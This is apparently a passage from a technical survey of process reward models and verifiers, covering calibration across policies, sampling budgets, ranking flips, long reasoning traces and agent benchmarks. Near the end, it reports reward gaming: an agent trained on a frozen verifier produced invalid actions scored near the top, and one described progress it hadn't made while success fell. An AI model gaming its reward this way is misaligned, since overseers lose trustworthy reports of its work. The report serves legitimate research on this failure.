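More data from $\pi$ helps with any prefix that $\pi$ sometimes writes. A million attempts would include the rare opening about 100 times. If $\pi$ never writes a given opening, a developer can have $\pi'$ write the prefixes and $\pi$ complete them, since $V^\pi(s)$ is defined for any text. This improves coverage but doesn't change the error of target, because $\pi$ still writes the completions.

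### How far apart two values can be

The total variation distance between two policies' completions of $s$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the policies give to any set of completions. The correct completions are one such set, so

$$\big|V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi'}(s)\big| \le \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Small differences between the policies add up over a long solution. Suppose their distributions over the next step never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in total variation. It is then possible to draw steps for both policies together so that, as long as the two texts have matched so far, the next steps match with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. After $T$ steps the completions are still identical with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$, and therefore

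$$\big|V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi'}(s)\big| \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

With a difference of 1 percent per step and 100 steps to go, the bound is 0.63. Two policies' success probabilities can differ by this much even when someone comparing the policies step by step would hardly notice a difference. If $\pi$ makes a fatal mistake in 1 percent of its steps and $\pi'$ never does, $\pi$ succeeds 37 percent of the time and $\pi'$ always succeeds.

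The bound is often far too large, though. If one policy writes "Remaining flour: 6 cups" where the other writes "8 − 2 = 6", the distance between their completions may be close to 1 although they succeed equally often. Since $\pi$'s advantages along a completion telescope to $R - V^\pi(s)$, averaging over the completions that $\pi'$ writes gives the exact gap:

$$V^{\pi'}(s) - V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

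The gap comes from steps that change $\pi$'s chance of success and that the two policies take with different frequencies. A step that only changes the wording has an advantage of about zero for $\pi$, so it adds almost nothing to the gap.

The bound shrinks as the solution nears its end. At 1 percent per step, it is 0.10 with ten steps left and 0 once the answer is written, because no steps remain where the policies could differ. The actual gap needn't shrink steadily. In the flour problem, A and B differ by 0.7 just before the last step, because that step is the division.

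Once an answer is finished, the only error left is fitting error, which can be small even for a new policy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a reward for complete answers on the answers of four models, froze it, and used it to train a fifth model, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps. Over 25,600 sampled answers, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the model's true accuracy, even as the model changed.

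Search also changes the deployed policy. A good search raises the chance of success, so a score that is exact for the model alone can be much too low for the model with search.

### Six models and one verifier

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured how far a verifier's scores were from the success rates of the models using it. They define success probability for a specific language model and point out that a verifier's input doesn't identify the model or the inference method. They tested two Llama models, two Qwen models, and two models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The problems came from MATH-500 and from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose 60 problems are much harder.

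Each model generated eight solutions to each problem at temperature 0.7. It then generated eight completions from every prefix of every solution, and the fraction that reached the right answer served as the true success rate. The main verifier was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues had released.

Most of its errors were overestimates. Park and colleagues then refitted the verifier using the rollouts of the model it was to score, on 500 training problems from MATH. They gave it a new output head and small trainable additions to some of its layers. The new head outputs three numbers, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the model's likely success rate. For the $\beta$-quantile $\hat r$ and an observed rate $\tilde p$, the loss is

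$$\beta\max(0,\tilde p-\hat r) + (1-\beta)\max(0,\hat r-\tilde p).$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equal underestimate, so the head learns to predict a value that the true rate exceeds about 90 percent of the time.

The table gives the expected calibration error before and after refitting, with the median as the refitted score. This error is the difference between the average score and the average success rate within each group of predictions with similar scores, averaged across groups with more weight on larger ones. Accuracy is for a single attempt.

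| Model | MATH-500 accuracy | Error before | Error after | AIME accuracy | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 0.237 | 0.152 | 2.7% | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 70% | 0.155 | 0.141 | 9.3% | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 0.098 | 0.086 | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 67% | 0.131 | 0.091 | 7.8% | 0.476 | 0.076 |
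| R1-Qwen 7B | 76% | 0.110 | 0.086 | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worse for weaker models and harder problems. The MATH-500 column fits this well, but on AIME the weakest model has the smallest error and the strongest has the largest. This is probably because the 1B Llama model's attempts at AIME problems are visibly bad, so the verifier correctly gives many of them low scores. When every group of scores gets equal weight, whatever its size, the 1B model does have the largest AIME error, 0.49, against 0.37 for R1-Qwen. So a given score is most misleading for a weak model, but weak models receive high scores less often.

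Estimating each success rate from only eight completions adds $V(1-V)/8$ to the mean squared error. This is at most about 0.03, which is too little to explain the errors. For the 1B model on MATH-500, the mean squared error was 0.24 before refitting and 0.07 after. The low calibration errors after refitting don't show that the verifier estimates $V^{\pi'}$ accurately at each prefix, because good calibration for $\pi'$ is a weaker property. As Park and colleagues note, any predictor that ignores its input and returns the average success rate has a calibration error of zero. For example, the 1B model almost never solves an AIME problem, so a verifier that always outputs 0 would be nearly perfectly calibrated for it on AIME.

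### Choosing how many solutions to sample

Overestimates matter when a developer uses the score to set a budget. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number of attempts needed to get at least one correct solution with probability $C$ is

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up. For $C = 0.99$, a success rate of 0.9 calls for 2 attempts, 0.5 calls for 7 and 0.05 calls for 90. Park and colleagues set the budget for each question in this way, up to a maximum of 64, and then chose among the sampled solutions with the original verifier.

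With the raw score, the rule allotted an average of 1.04 samples per question on MATH-500. It allots a single sample only when the score is at least 0.99, so the verifier must have scored almost every question that high. The 1B Llama model reached 23 percent accuracy, the same as with a single attempt, compared with 48 percent using the full budget of 64 samples. With the refitted score (its 10th percentile, to be cautious), the model reached 46 percent using 64 percent of the full budget. The 7B Qwen model reached 84 percent using 23 percent of the budget, compared with 85 percent using all 64 samples. On AIME, the rule again allotted little more than one sample per question with the raw score. With the refitted score, it allotted more than 90 percent of the full budget for every model.

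The raw score gave all six models the same budget because the rule sets the budget before the model writes anything. At that point the verifier's only input is the question, so its score is the same for a model that succeeds 23 percent of the time and one that succeeds 80 percent of the time. Fitting the verifier better could not make that score accurate for both models.

### What the overestimates consist of

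The overestimates in these results reflect at least three differences, so they don't measure the error of target for an outcome-trained verifier. The verifier was trained for a different purpose, a different policy continues the solution, and the AIME questions are harder than those the verifier was trained on. Zhang and colleagues filtered the training labels so that the verifier would judge whether steps are correct. A question with no steps after it contains no mistakes, so a score near 1 is a reasonable judgement of correctness, though it is useless for setting a budget.

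Park and colleagues also examined Math-Shepherd, an older verifier trained on rollout labels, which is a better test. When its raw score was used to set the sampling budget, the 1B Llama model got between five and six samples per question on MATH-500 and reached 32 percent accuracy, compared with 38 percent with the full budget and 36 percent after refitting. The raw score was therefore still too optimistic for this model, but much less so.

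Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, compared the same two verifiers on the same six models. Math-Shepherd had the lower mean squared error in all twelve comparisons. On AIME, its error ranged from 0.13 to 0.36, while the Qwen verifier's ranged from 0.45 to 0.72. This suggests that much of the optimism in the main experiment came from reading a judgement of correctness as a probability of success.

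On MATH-500, Math-Shepherd's errors also shifted from mostly overestimates to mostly underestimates as the models got stronger. Overestimates made up 95 percent of its squared error for the 1B Llama model, 76 percent for the 7B Qwen model, and only about a third for the two R1 models. We would expect this under the value reading if the policy behind Math-Shepherd's rollouts was stronger than the 1B model and weaker than the R1 models. But the R1 models also write much longer solutions, with many checks and corrections, so poor coverage could have produced the same low scores. On AIME, overestimates dominated for all six models.

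Qiao and colleagues came closest to separating the two parts of the error. They trained a verifier on rollouts from InternVL2.5 models, which read images as well as text, and first tested it against labels from the same source. The errors centred on zero for held-out problems from a collection used in training, but were much larger for geometry problems from a collection left out of training. The policy was the same in both tests, so these were errors of fit.

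Qiao and colleagues then took held-out prefixes from another familiar collection and had a weak 2-billion-parameter model complete each one 16 times. The verifier's scores were now too high on average. Because the prefixes were of a familiar kind, the shift probably came mostly from the change of policy. The bias was larger on an unfamiliar benchmark, where the weak model had also written the prefixes, but there the error from the change of policy is again mixed with the error from unfamiliar inputs. They show these results only as distributions of errors and don't give a number for the average shift.

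### Scores with a measure of their own reliability

Several verifiers from 2026 output a distribution over possible success rates, so a search can treat an estimate of 0.6 with a narrow distribution differently from one with a wide distribution. Whether this helps with a new policy depends on which source of error the distribution describes.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, model the noise that comes from having few rollouts. Their verifier, BetaPRM, outputs two numbers for each prefix, a mean $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which define a Beta distribution over the success rate. They train it to give high probability to the number of successes $K$ observed in $N = 16$ rollouts. The model implies that the observed fraction varies by

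$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{K}{N}\right) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1} + \frac{\kappa}{\kappa+1}\cdot\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{N}.$$

The first term is the verifier's uncertainty about the true success rate, and the second is sampling noise from the rollouts, which shrinks toward zero as $N$ grows. With $\mu = 0.2$, $\kappa = 15$ and 16 rollouts, the two terms are almost equal.

They define the success rate as $\Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x, s_{\le t})$, where $x$ is the question and $s_{\le t}$ the steps so far. Like Yu and colleagues' formula, this notation omits the policy. But the rollouts come from particular models, so the Beta distribution describes the verifier's uncertainty about the success rate of those models.

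More rollouts make the distribution narrower without moving it towards the deployed policy's success rate. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a formula for the probability that a step's true success rate lies below a chosen threshold, given $k$ successes in $N$ rollouts. Suppose A completes the flour prefix 16 times and succeeds 3 times. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true rate is below one half is now 99.4 percent. That conclusion is right for A but wrong for B, whose rate is 0.9, and more rollouts from A would only make it look more certain.

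Li and colleagues found that BetaPRM improved best-of-16 accuracy over a standard verifier by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, depending on the base model. Using its reliability estimates to allocate samples also reduced the number of generated tokens by up to a third. But the candidate solutions came from InternVL2.5-8B, and the training rollouts came from the same series of models, so the experiment provides little evidence about a change of policy. When Qiao and colleagues tested BetaPRM on prefixes and completions from the newer InternVL3-8B, its calibration error averaged 0.286, compared with 0.257 for a standard verifier. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 0.251 and 0.226. Noise from 16 rollouts can account for at most 0.016 of the mean squared error, which was above 0.2 for both verifiers, so there was little to gain from modelling that noise better.

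Qiao and colleagues try to deal with both kinds of error in BayesianPRM. It has 20 output heads, which give 20 estimates $r_m$ for each prefix. A second network learns from held-out rollouts which heads to trust for a given prefix and assigns them weights $\alpha_m$. To counter overestimation on weaker policies, BayesianPRM then shifts weight to the lower estimates:

$$\alpha'_m \propto \alpha_m\, e^{-r_m/0.05}.$$

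The final score averages the estimates using the new weights. This method reduced the average calibration error from the standard verifier's 0.257 to 0.186 with InternVL3-8B, and from 0.226 to 0.158 with Qwen3-VL-8B.

However, the size of the downward shift depends on how much the heads disagree, which is a sign of poor fit, and not on the deployed policy. If two equally weighted heads estimate 0.7 and 0.8, the score falls from 0.75 to about 0.71. If both estimate 0.9, it stays at 0.9. A verifier trained on B's solutions could have 20 heads that all give the flour prefix 0.9, correctly for B, and the score would remain 0.9 even if A continued and succeeded with probability 0.2. When the deployed policy is stronger than the generating policy, any correction lowers a score that should rise.

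A further experiment by Qiao and colleagues gives some idea of how much the policy behind the labels matters. They again trained the heads on the original rollouts, but trained the weighting network on rollouts from InternVL3-8B, the deployed policy. The average calibration error fell from 0.186 to 0.126. Part of this drop may come from differences in how answers were judged for the two sets of labels, but the new labels covered only a fifth of the data and changed only the weights given to existing estimates.

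## Whether the ranking of partial solutions carries over to another policy

A verifier's probabilities can be badly wrong for a new policy and still rank partial solutions correctly. Best-of-N and beam search use only the order of the scores. If two prefixes score 0.95 and 0.90 when the deployed policy's success rates from them are 0.3 and 0.1, a beam search that keeps one prefix still keeps the better one. But Park and colleagues' sampling budgets need accurate probabilities, and a weighted majority vote, which adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer, depends on how large the scores are.

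### When two policies agree on the order

Let $\pi$ again be the generating policy and $\pi'$ the deployed one. The values of $\pi$ put a set of candidates in the right order for $\pi'$ if

$$V^{\pi'}(s) = g\big(V^{\pi}(s)\big)$$

for every candidate $s$ in the set, where $g$ is some strictly increasing function. This $g$ can differ from one question to the next, because a search never compares a prefix of one question with a prefix of another.

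A verifier can look accurate overall but be useless for search. Suppose it scores every partial solution to an easy question 0.9 and every partial solution to a hard question 0.1. Its scores will correlate well with success, but they can't help choose between two partial solutions to the same question. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) reports nearly this pattern for robots. After fine-tuning on a policy's own rollouts, a value estimator's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 to 0.80 with the eventual returns. Among the candidate actions at a single decision point, the correlation stayed between -0.05 and 0.05. A high correlation over a whole dataset is therefore poor evidence that a ranking will carry over to another policy, since the ranking may not even work for the original one.

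A simple model shows what agreement between policies requires. Suppose that finishing from $s$ takes $n_k(s)$ steps of each kind $k$, that a policy gets a step of kind $k$ right with probability $p_k$, and that it never repairs a mistake. Then

$$\log V(s) = \sum_k n_k(s)\,\log p_k.$$

If partial solutions differ only in how many steps of one kind remain, every policy ranks the one with the fewest remaining steps first. Two policies can rank partial solutions differently only when completing them requires different skills.

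### How the order flips

Suppose a problem has two possible routes. Route X needs ten routine calculations, and route Y needs a single insight.

| | Weak policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| Each calculation | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Route X (ten calculations) | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Route Y (one insight) | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The strong policy is better at both skills, but it succeeds more often on X, whereas the weak policy succeeds more often on Y. A perfect verifier trained on the weak policy's solutions therefore gives Y the higher score. If a search uses that verifier to commit the strong policy to one route, the policy succeeds 80 percent of the time instead of 90. The drop is larger in the reverse case, where using a verifier trained on the strong policy's solutions commits the weak policy to X and cuts its success rate from 50 to 35 percent.

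The ranking flips because the insight is about as risky as 6.6 calculations for the weak policy ($\log 0.5/\log 0.9 \approx 6.6$) but about as risky as 22 for the strong one. If X needs six calculations or fewer, both policies should take X, and if it needs 23 or more, both should take Y. From 7 to 22, the strong policy should take X and the weak policy should take Y. If the strong policy instead had the insight about 94 percent of the time, the insight would be about as risky as 6.6 calculations for it too, and the two policies would always agree.

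Moving from the weak policy to the strong one raises the value of X by 0.56 and the value of Y by 0.30. The order flips because X gains 0.26 more than Y, which exceeds the weak policy's margin of 0.15 in favour of Y. Large errors in the probabilities don't flip the order by themselves. If both values had risen by 0.45, the verifier's scores would be far too low for both routes but would still rank them correctly. A flip does no harm if the beam is wide enough to keep both routes.

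A finished solution, unlike a partial one, has the same value under every policy, so we should expect best-of-N, which ranks only finished solutions, to degrade less than beam search when the policy changes.

Some experiments have one model continue another's reasoning. In *Reasoning Relay* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model took over from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a quarter of the way through and reached the right answer 36 percent of the time, against a baseline of 61 percent for a full chain. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) reports that the usefulness of a partial chain depends on the task, on the receiving model's competence, and on whether that model may keep reasoning or must answer at once. But these are average success rates, which can change a lot without changing how partial solutions rank.

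To measure flips directly, one would have two policies complete the same prefixes many times and compare the resulting orders. Most of the available evidence instead shows whether a verifier trained on one policy's data improves another policy's accuracy, which depends on the verifier's errors of fit as well as on flips.

### Verifiers trained on other models' solutions

In an early failure, reported in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a verifier for a PaLM 2 model on the human step labels in PRM800K, whose solutions GPT-4 had written. The verifier was easy to exploit, even with best-of-N sampling. They suspected that the difference between GPT-4's solutions and PaLM 2's was the cause, and switched to labels from their own model's rollouts.

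The improvement Snell and colleagues got by changing their verifier's training data isn't evidence that the ranking of partial solutions flips between policies, though it is often cited as a reason to train a verifier on the deployed policy's data. Human step labels don't depend on which policy finishes the solution, and best-of-N compares only finished solutions. If the change of model made the original verifier less accurate, it must have been because the verifier misjudged unfamiliar text. Snell and colleagues also changed both the kind of label and the source of the solutions, so the improvement could have come from either.

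*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, by researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and three Chinese universities, reports a much larger comparison. The researchers used several published verifiers to guide searches by Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, with budgets of up to 256 samples. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500.

| Verifier | Network it started from | Source of training solutions | Search with Llama 3.1 8B |
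|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B | Worse than majority vote |
| RLHFlow-Mistral | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Worse than majority vote |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeekMath 7B | Worse than majority vote |
| Skywork | Qwen2.5-Math | Llama 2 and Qwen2-Math | Improves well with budget |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Qwen2.5-Math | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math | Improves well with budget |

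Best-of-N usually beat the searches that select partial solutions when the verifier was Math-Shepherd or one of the RLHFlow verifiers, but search usually won with the other verifiers. The researchers conclude that verifiers generalise poorly across policies, and that selecting every step with a mismatched verifier is likely to trap the search in a poor solution. These results fit the expectation that rankings of finished solutions transfer better than rankings of partial ones.

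However, a mismatch between policies can't explain the difference between the rows, because none of these verifiers learned from Llama 3.1 8B's solutions and some worked well anyway. The verifiers that worked were all built on Qwen2.5-Math, a strong mathematical model, and those that failed were all built on other networks. The researchers mention the starting network as an explanation, and they also found that verifiers that were better at finding errors in solutions gave better search results. Starting from the deployed policy's own network apparently didn't help much, since both RLHFlow verifiers did so and failed. Separating these explanations would require a verifier trained on Llama 3.1 8B's own rollouts, which the comparison didn't include.

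The two RLHFlow verifiers started from the same network, so comparing them isolates one effect of the training data. One was trained on DeepSeek solutions, which averaged 333 tokens, and the other on Mistral solutions, which averaged 237. With the same policy and budget, searches guided by the DeepSeek-trained verifier used nearly twice as many tokens. In one example, the Mistral-trained verifier gave high scores to short, wrong solutions, while the DeepSeek-trained verifier led the search to a longer, correct one. So a verifier can bias a search toward the solution lengths typical of the policy that generated its training data, and selecting at every step may amplify that bias.

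The same researchers report that a 7-billion-parameter verifier gave strong results with a 72-billion-parameter policy, and they see this as a step towards weak models supervising strong ones. But a verifier can be small even when a strong policy generated its training data. Setlur and colleagues' provers also helped policies of other sizes, although always in combination with an estimate of the policy's own value.

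Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, changed the deployed policy and kept the verifier the same. They trained the verifier on solutions sampled from PaLM 2-S, the smaller of two PaLM 2 models, with soft labels from up to 32 of the same model's rollouts per prefix. They then used it to choose among finished solutions by PaLM 2-S, the larger PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The tasks were GSM8K and MBPP, a set of beginners' programming problems. Accuracy in percent was as follows.

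| Policy | GSM8K: one attempt | Majority vote | Verifier | MBPP: one attempt | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 61.6 | 78.7 | 90.5 | 41.7 | 57.8 |
| PaLM 2-L | 80.7 | 89.4 | 92.6 | 42.4 | 57.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.5 | 86.2 | 89.1 | 66.2 | 68.2 |

The verifier helped all three policies. On GSM8K, it beat the majority vote by 11.8 points for PaLM 2-S, which generated its training data, and by about 3 points for PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5. The gains were smaller for those two partly because they had less room to improve. But the verifier also removed a smaller share of their majority-vote errors, 30 percent for PaLM 2-L and 21 percent for GPT-3.5, compared with 55 percent for PaLM 2-S.

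The two PaLM models were about equally good at the MBPP problems, and the verifier improved them by almost the same amount. GPT-3.5, a much stronger model from another family, gained only 2 points. Its family or its strength may explain the smaller gain, but with three models we can't tell which mattered more.

We can't learn much about partial solutions from this experiment, because the scores in the MBPP columns combine only the last three steps of each program. When Wang, Li and colleagues used the scores of all steps, accuracy fell to 54.2 percent for PaLM 2-S, below the 56.8 percent of a verifier that scored only the finished program. So the early scores didn't help even for the policy that generated the data, probably because the outcome is hard to predict from the first few lines.

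### Long reasoning traces

Whether the ranking carries over is harder to predict for models that reason at length before answering, because their partial solutions look very different from the short worked answers that most verifiers were trained on.

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a value model on partial reasoning traces from four DeepSeek models, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but used only the 1.5B model to complete them. They collected 14 traces per problem and cut each off at four points, which gave 56 labelled completions per problem and about 2.5 million in total. The value model therefore learned to predict how often the 1.5B model, the weakest of the four, would succeed from a given partial solution, even when a much stronger model had written it.

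The model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, guided a search that chose among blocks of 4,096 tokens and ended with a weighted majority vote. The table shows average accuracy in percent on four high-school competitions.

| Policy | Samples | Majority vote | Weighted vote, no search | Search and weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 256 | 39.7 | 43.2 | 45.7 |
| 7B | 128 | 50.5 | | 56.4 |
| 14B | 64 | 59.6 | | 61.0 |

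The improvement over a majority vote was as large for the 7B policy as for the 1.5B one, but much smaller for the 14B. Wang, Zhou and colleagues think the 14B model's reasoning may be too unlike the 1.5B model's completions, and they recommend training new value models on rollouts from policies of similar ability. The larger policies also had fewer samples to choose from, which may explain part of the decline.

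These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence about the ranking of prefixes than the overall gains suggest. For the 1.5B policy, weighting the final votes accounts for 3.5 of the 6 points gained, and selecting blocks during the search adds the other 2.5. For the larger policies, there is no result for weighted voting without search, so the whole gain could come from scoring finished solutions. The 14B average also combines mixed results. Search raised accuracy by about 6 points on each of the two 2024 competitions but lowered it from 67.0 to 59.6 percent on the 2025 AIME. Each competition has 30 problems, so this is a loss of about two.

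The value model counts an unfinished solution as a failure, and up to half of the 1.5B model's solutions reach the length limit. A high score therefore partly means that the 1.5B model is likely to finish within the limit. With guidance, that model's solutions were 12 percent shorter on average. Shorter solutions would probably help any policy that tends to repeat itself, but they might hurt a policy that uses the extra tokens well.

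The value model seems to have lost little of its usefulness when the policy was trained further. Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained the 1.5B policy with PPO for 2,250 steps, with answer correctness as the only reward, and then guided it with the original value model. Search still did better than either kind of vote. This is a fairly weak test, since the new policy started from the generating policy and a penalty kept the two close.

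Older verifiers were much less useful on the same traces. With the 1.5B policy, search guided by two 7-billion-parameter verifiers, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Math-Shepherd, reached 40.2 and 41.6 percent, compared with 39.7 for a majority vote. A 1.5-billion-parameter preference model trained on the long traces reached 42.3, even though it was trained with a pairwise loss and its scores aren't success rates. Training on long traces may therefore matter more than the verifier's size or the exact meaning of its score, although the differences are only slightly larger than the noise. Math-Shepherd did no worse than the Qwen verifier here but far worse in the searches with Llama 3.1 8B, so a verifier that transfers well to one policy may not transfer well to another.

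*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) reports another possible problem. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen verifier scored traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Flash Thinking model on 1,000 problems, and the two sets of scores overlapped heavily. The paper interprets this as a limited ability to tell good traces from bad. But two good models should often get similar scores, and comparing scores by source can't show whether the verifier ranks correct traces above incorrect ones.

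### Agents

Agents choose actions one at a time and often can't undo them, so the ranking of candidates at each step matters directly. *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (2024) trains a verifier explicitly on this ranking, using pairs of actions from the same state in which one has a higher estimated value than the other. Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, generated the actions. An agent using the verifier samples five actions at each step and takes the one with the highest score. The paper measures the effect on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, by the change in average reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

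| Policy | Alone | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The paper attributes the smaller gains for the other three models to their unfamiliar states and actions. But all four models reach nearly the same final score, so the stronger ones may have gained less because they started closer to what a verifier of this quality can achieve. A comparison on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, supports the second explanation. On 100 test questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.31 alone, 0.44 with the verifier trained on Phi-3-mini's data and 0.46 with one trained on its own data, so matched data gained it two more questions.

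*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) provides perhaps the best test of whether rankings of intermediate actions transfer, because the matched and mismatched policies started at almost the same level. The verifier learned from 80,000 attempts to fix software bugs by successive versions of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from none by GPT-4o. In the table, "lookahead" means sampling four actions at each step and taking the best, and "selection" means choosing among five complete attempts. The figures are percentages of 50 tasks solved.

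| Policy | Alone | Lookahead | Selection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based | 22.8 | 32.4 | 32.3 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 29.2 | 34.0 | 40.0 |

GPT-4o gained 7 points from lookahead, while the matched policy gained nearly 10. GPT-4o gained 12 points from selection, while the matched policy gained 9.5. We would expect this pattern if rankings of finished attempts transfer better than rankings of partial ones, but neither difference is reliable, since one task is worth 2 points and the lookahead gap is about the size of its standard error. It is safer to conclude that most of the benefit of lookahead remained when the model family changed. Both policies used the same agent software, which fixes the format of their actions, and this probably helped.

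Feng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RewardFlow*, show that when the format isn't fixed, a verifier can score another policy's invalid actions far above valid ones. They used frozen scores from AgentPRM, a published verifier for agents, to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They stopped the run early and examined 100 of the policy's actions. The environment allowed none of them, in many cases because the policy had joined several commands into one, but their average raw score was 97.8. In the same 100 states, the environment allowed every action from AgentPRM's own policy, and the average score was 0.19.

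The ranking in those states was as wrong as it could be because the verifier had never learned how to score text containing a forbidden action, and the set-up did not check whether an action was allowed before scoring it. Differences in skill between policies did not cause the error. A forbidden action is useless to every policy, so exact values for any policy would have ranked the allowed actions at least as high.

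A second run used Web-Shepherd, a verifier for web agents, on WebShop. Between the first ten training steps and the last ten, the average score rose from 0.19 to 0.91 while the success rate fell from 3.9 to 0.6 percent. The verifier's input included the agent's past thoughts and actions but not the pages it had seen, so the agent could describe progress it hadn't made. In both runs, training also pushed the policy towards whatever the verifier scored highly. A search that chooses among a policy's ordinary samples optimizes the score much less strongly, so these failures don't show that the same verifiers would be useless for ranking.

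## What happens when the score is used to steer or train the policy

A search that uses the scores to choose steps changes the deployed policy, even if the model stays the same. The usual methods for improving a policy start from the value of the old policy, here $V^\pi$, and don't require it to describe the new one.

### Taking the best step

Suppose a verifier gives the exact value $V^\pi$, and a search always takes the next step with the highest value. $V^\pi(s)$ is a weighted average of the values after the possible next steps, so the highest of them is at least as large. The value therefore never falls on the way from the question $q$ to the finished solution $s_T$:

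$$V^\pi(q) \le V^\pi(s_1) \le \dots \le V^\pi(s_T) = R.$$

The search therefore does at least as well as $\pi$, by the policy improvement argument from reinforcement learning. For written solutions, the reward is 0 or 1, so if $\pi$ has any chance of solving the question, the search must end with a reward of 1. With an exact value function, the search would always solve a problem that $\pi$ solves only once in a million attempts.

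Actual searches fall well short of this, partly because they compare only a few sampled steps. The best of several samples from $\pi$ still has an expected value of at least $V^\pi(s)$, but all of them may be hopeless. Learned scores also contain errors, and choosing the highest score favours steps that were scored too high. If 16 steps all have a true value of 0.5 and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will average about 0.68. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) argues that repeated selection amplifies this bias from step to step. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) derives a limit on the number of candidates, beyond which a wider beam search gives worse results. The limit depends on how large the scorer's errors are compared with the real differences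 between candidates.

### Sampling steps in proportion to their value

A gentler method is to sample each step with probability

$$\pi_+(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,V^\pi([s,a])}{V^\pi(s)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that $\pi$ takes step $a$ given that it goes on to succeed. Over a whole solution $y$, each intermediate value appears once above the line and once below it, so the product of these probabilities is

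$$\pi_+(y\mid q) = \frac{\pi(y\mid q)\,R(y)}{V^\pi(q)}.$$

The result is exactly the distribution you get by sampling from $\pi$ repeatedly and keeping only the correct solutions.

Suppose 6 cups are left in the flour problem, and $\pi$ has two ways to continue. It can divide 6 by 3/4, or convert the flour into 24 quarter-cups and divide by 3.

| | Divide by 3/4 | Use quarter-cups |
|---|---|---|
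| How often $\pi$ takes this step | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| $V^\pi$ after the step | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| How often $\pi_+$ takes this step | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The products add up to 0.3, which is $\pi$'s value before the choice. At the last step, wrong answers have a value of 0, so the formula gives them probability 0. Every sampled solution is therefore correct, and half use each method, as with $\pi$'s own correct solutions.

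If the formula is used only to choose the method and $\pi$ then finishes alone, the success rate rises from 0.3 to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that the relative gain from one such choice equals the variance of the values divided by their squared mean. Here that is 0.03/0.09, or a third. The gain is tiny when the options have nearly equal values. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, and reweighting them raises the average from 0.5 to only 0.50005. Russo also points out that the common practice of fine-tuning a model on its own successful solutions trains it towards $\pi_+$. Such fine-tuning uses $V^\pi$ without estimating it.

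Often a developer wants more correct answers without moving far from $\pi$, for example to preserve the model's other abilities. The usual objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy is from $\pi$. The best policy for this objective multiplies the probability of each complete solution by $e^{R/\beta}$. The weight of a single step is therefore the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over $\pi$'s completions. With a reward of 0 or 1, a fraction $V^\pi$ of the completions contribute $e^{1/\beta}$ and the rest contribute 1:

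$$w(s,a) = 1 + \big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)\,V^\pi([s,a]).$$

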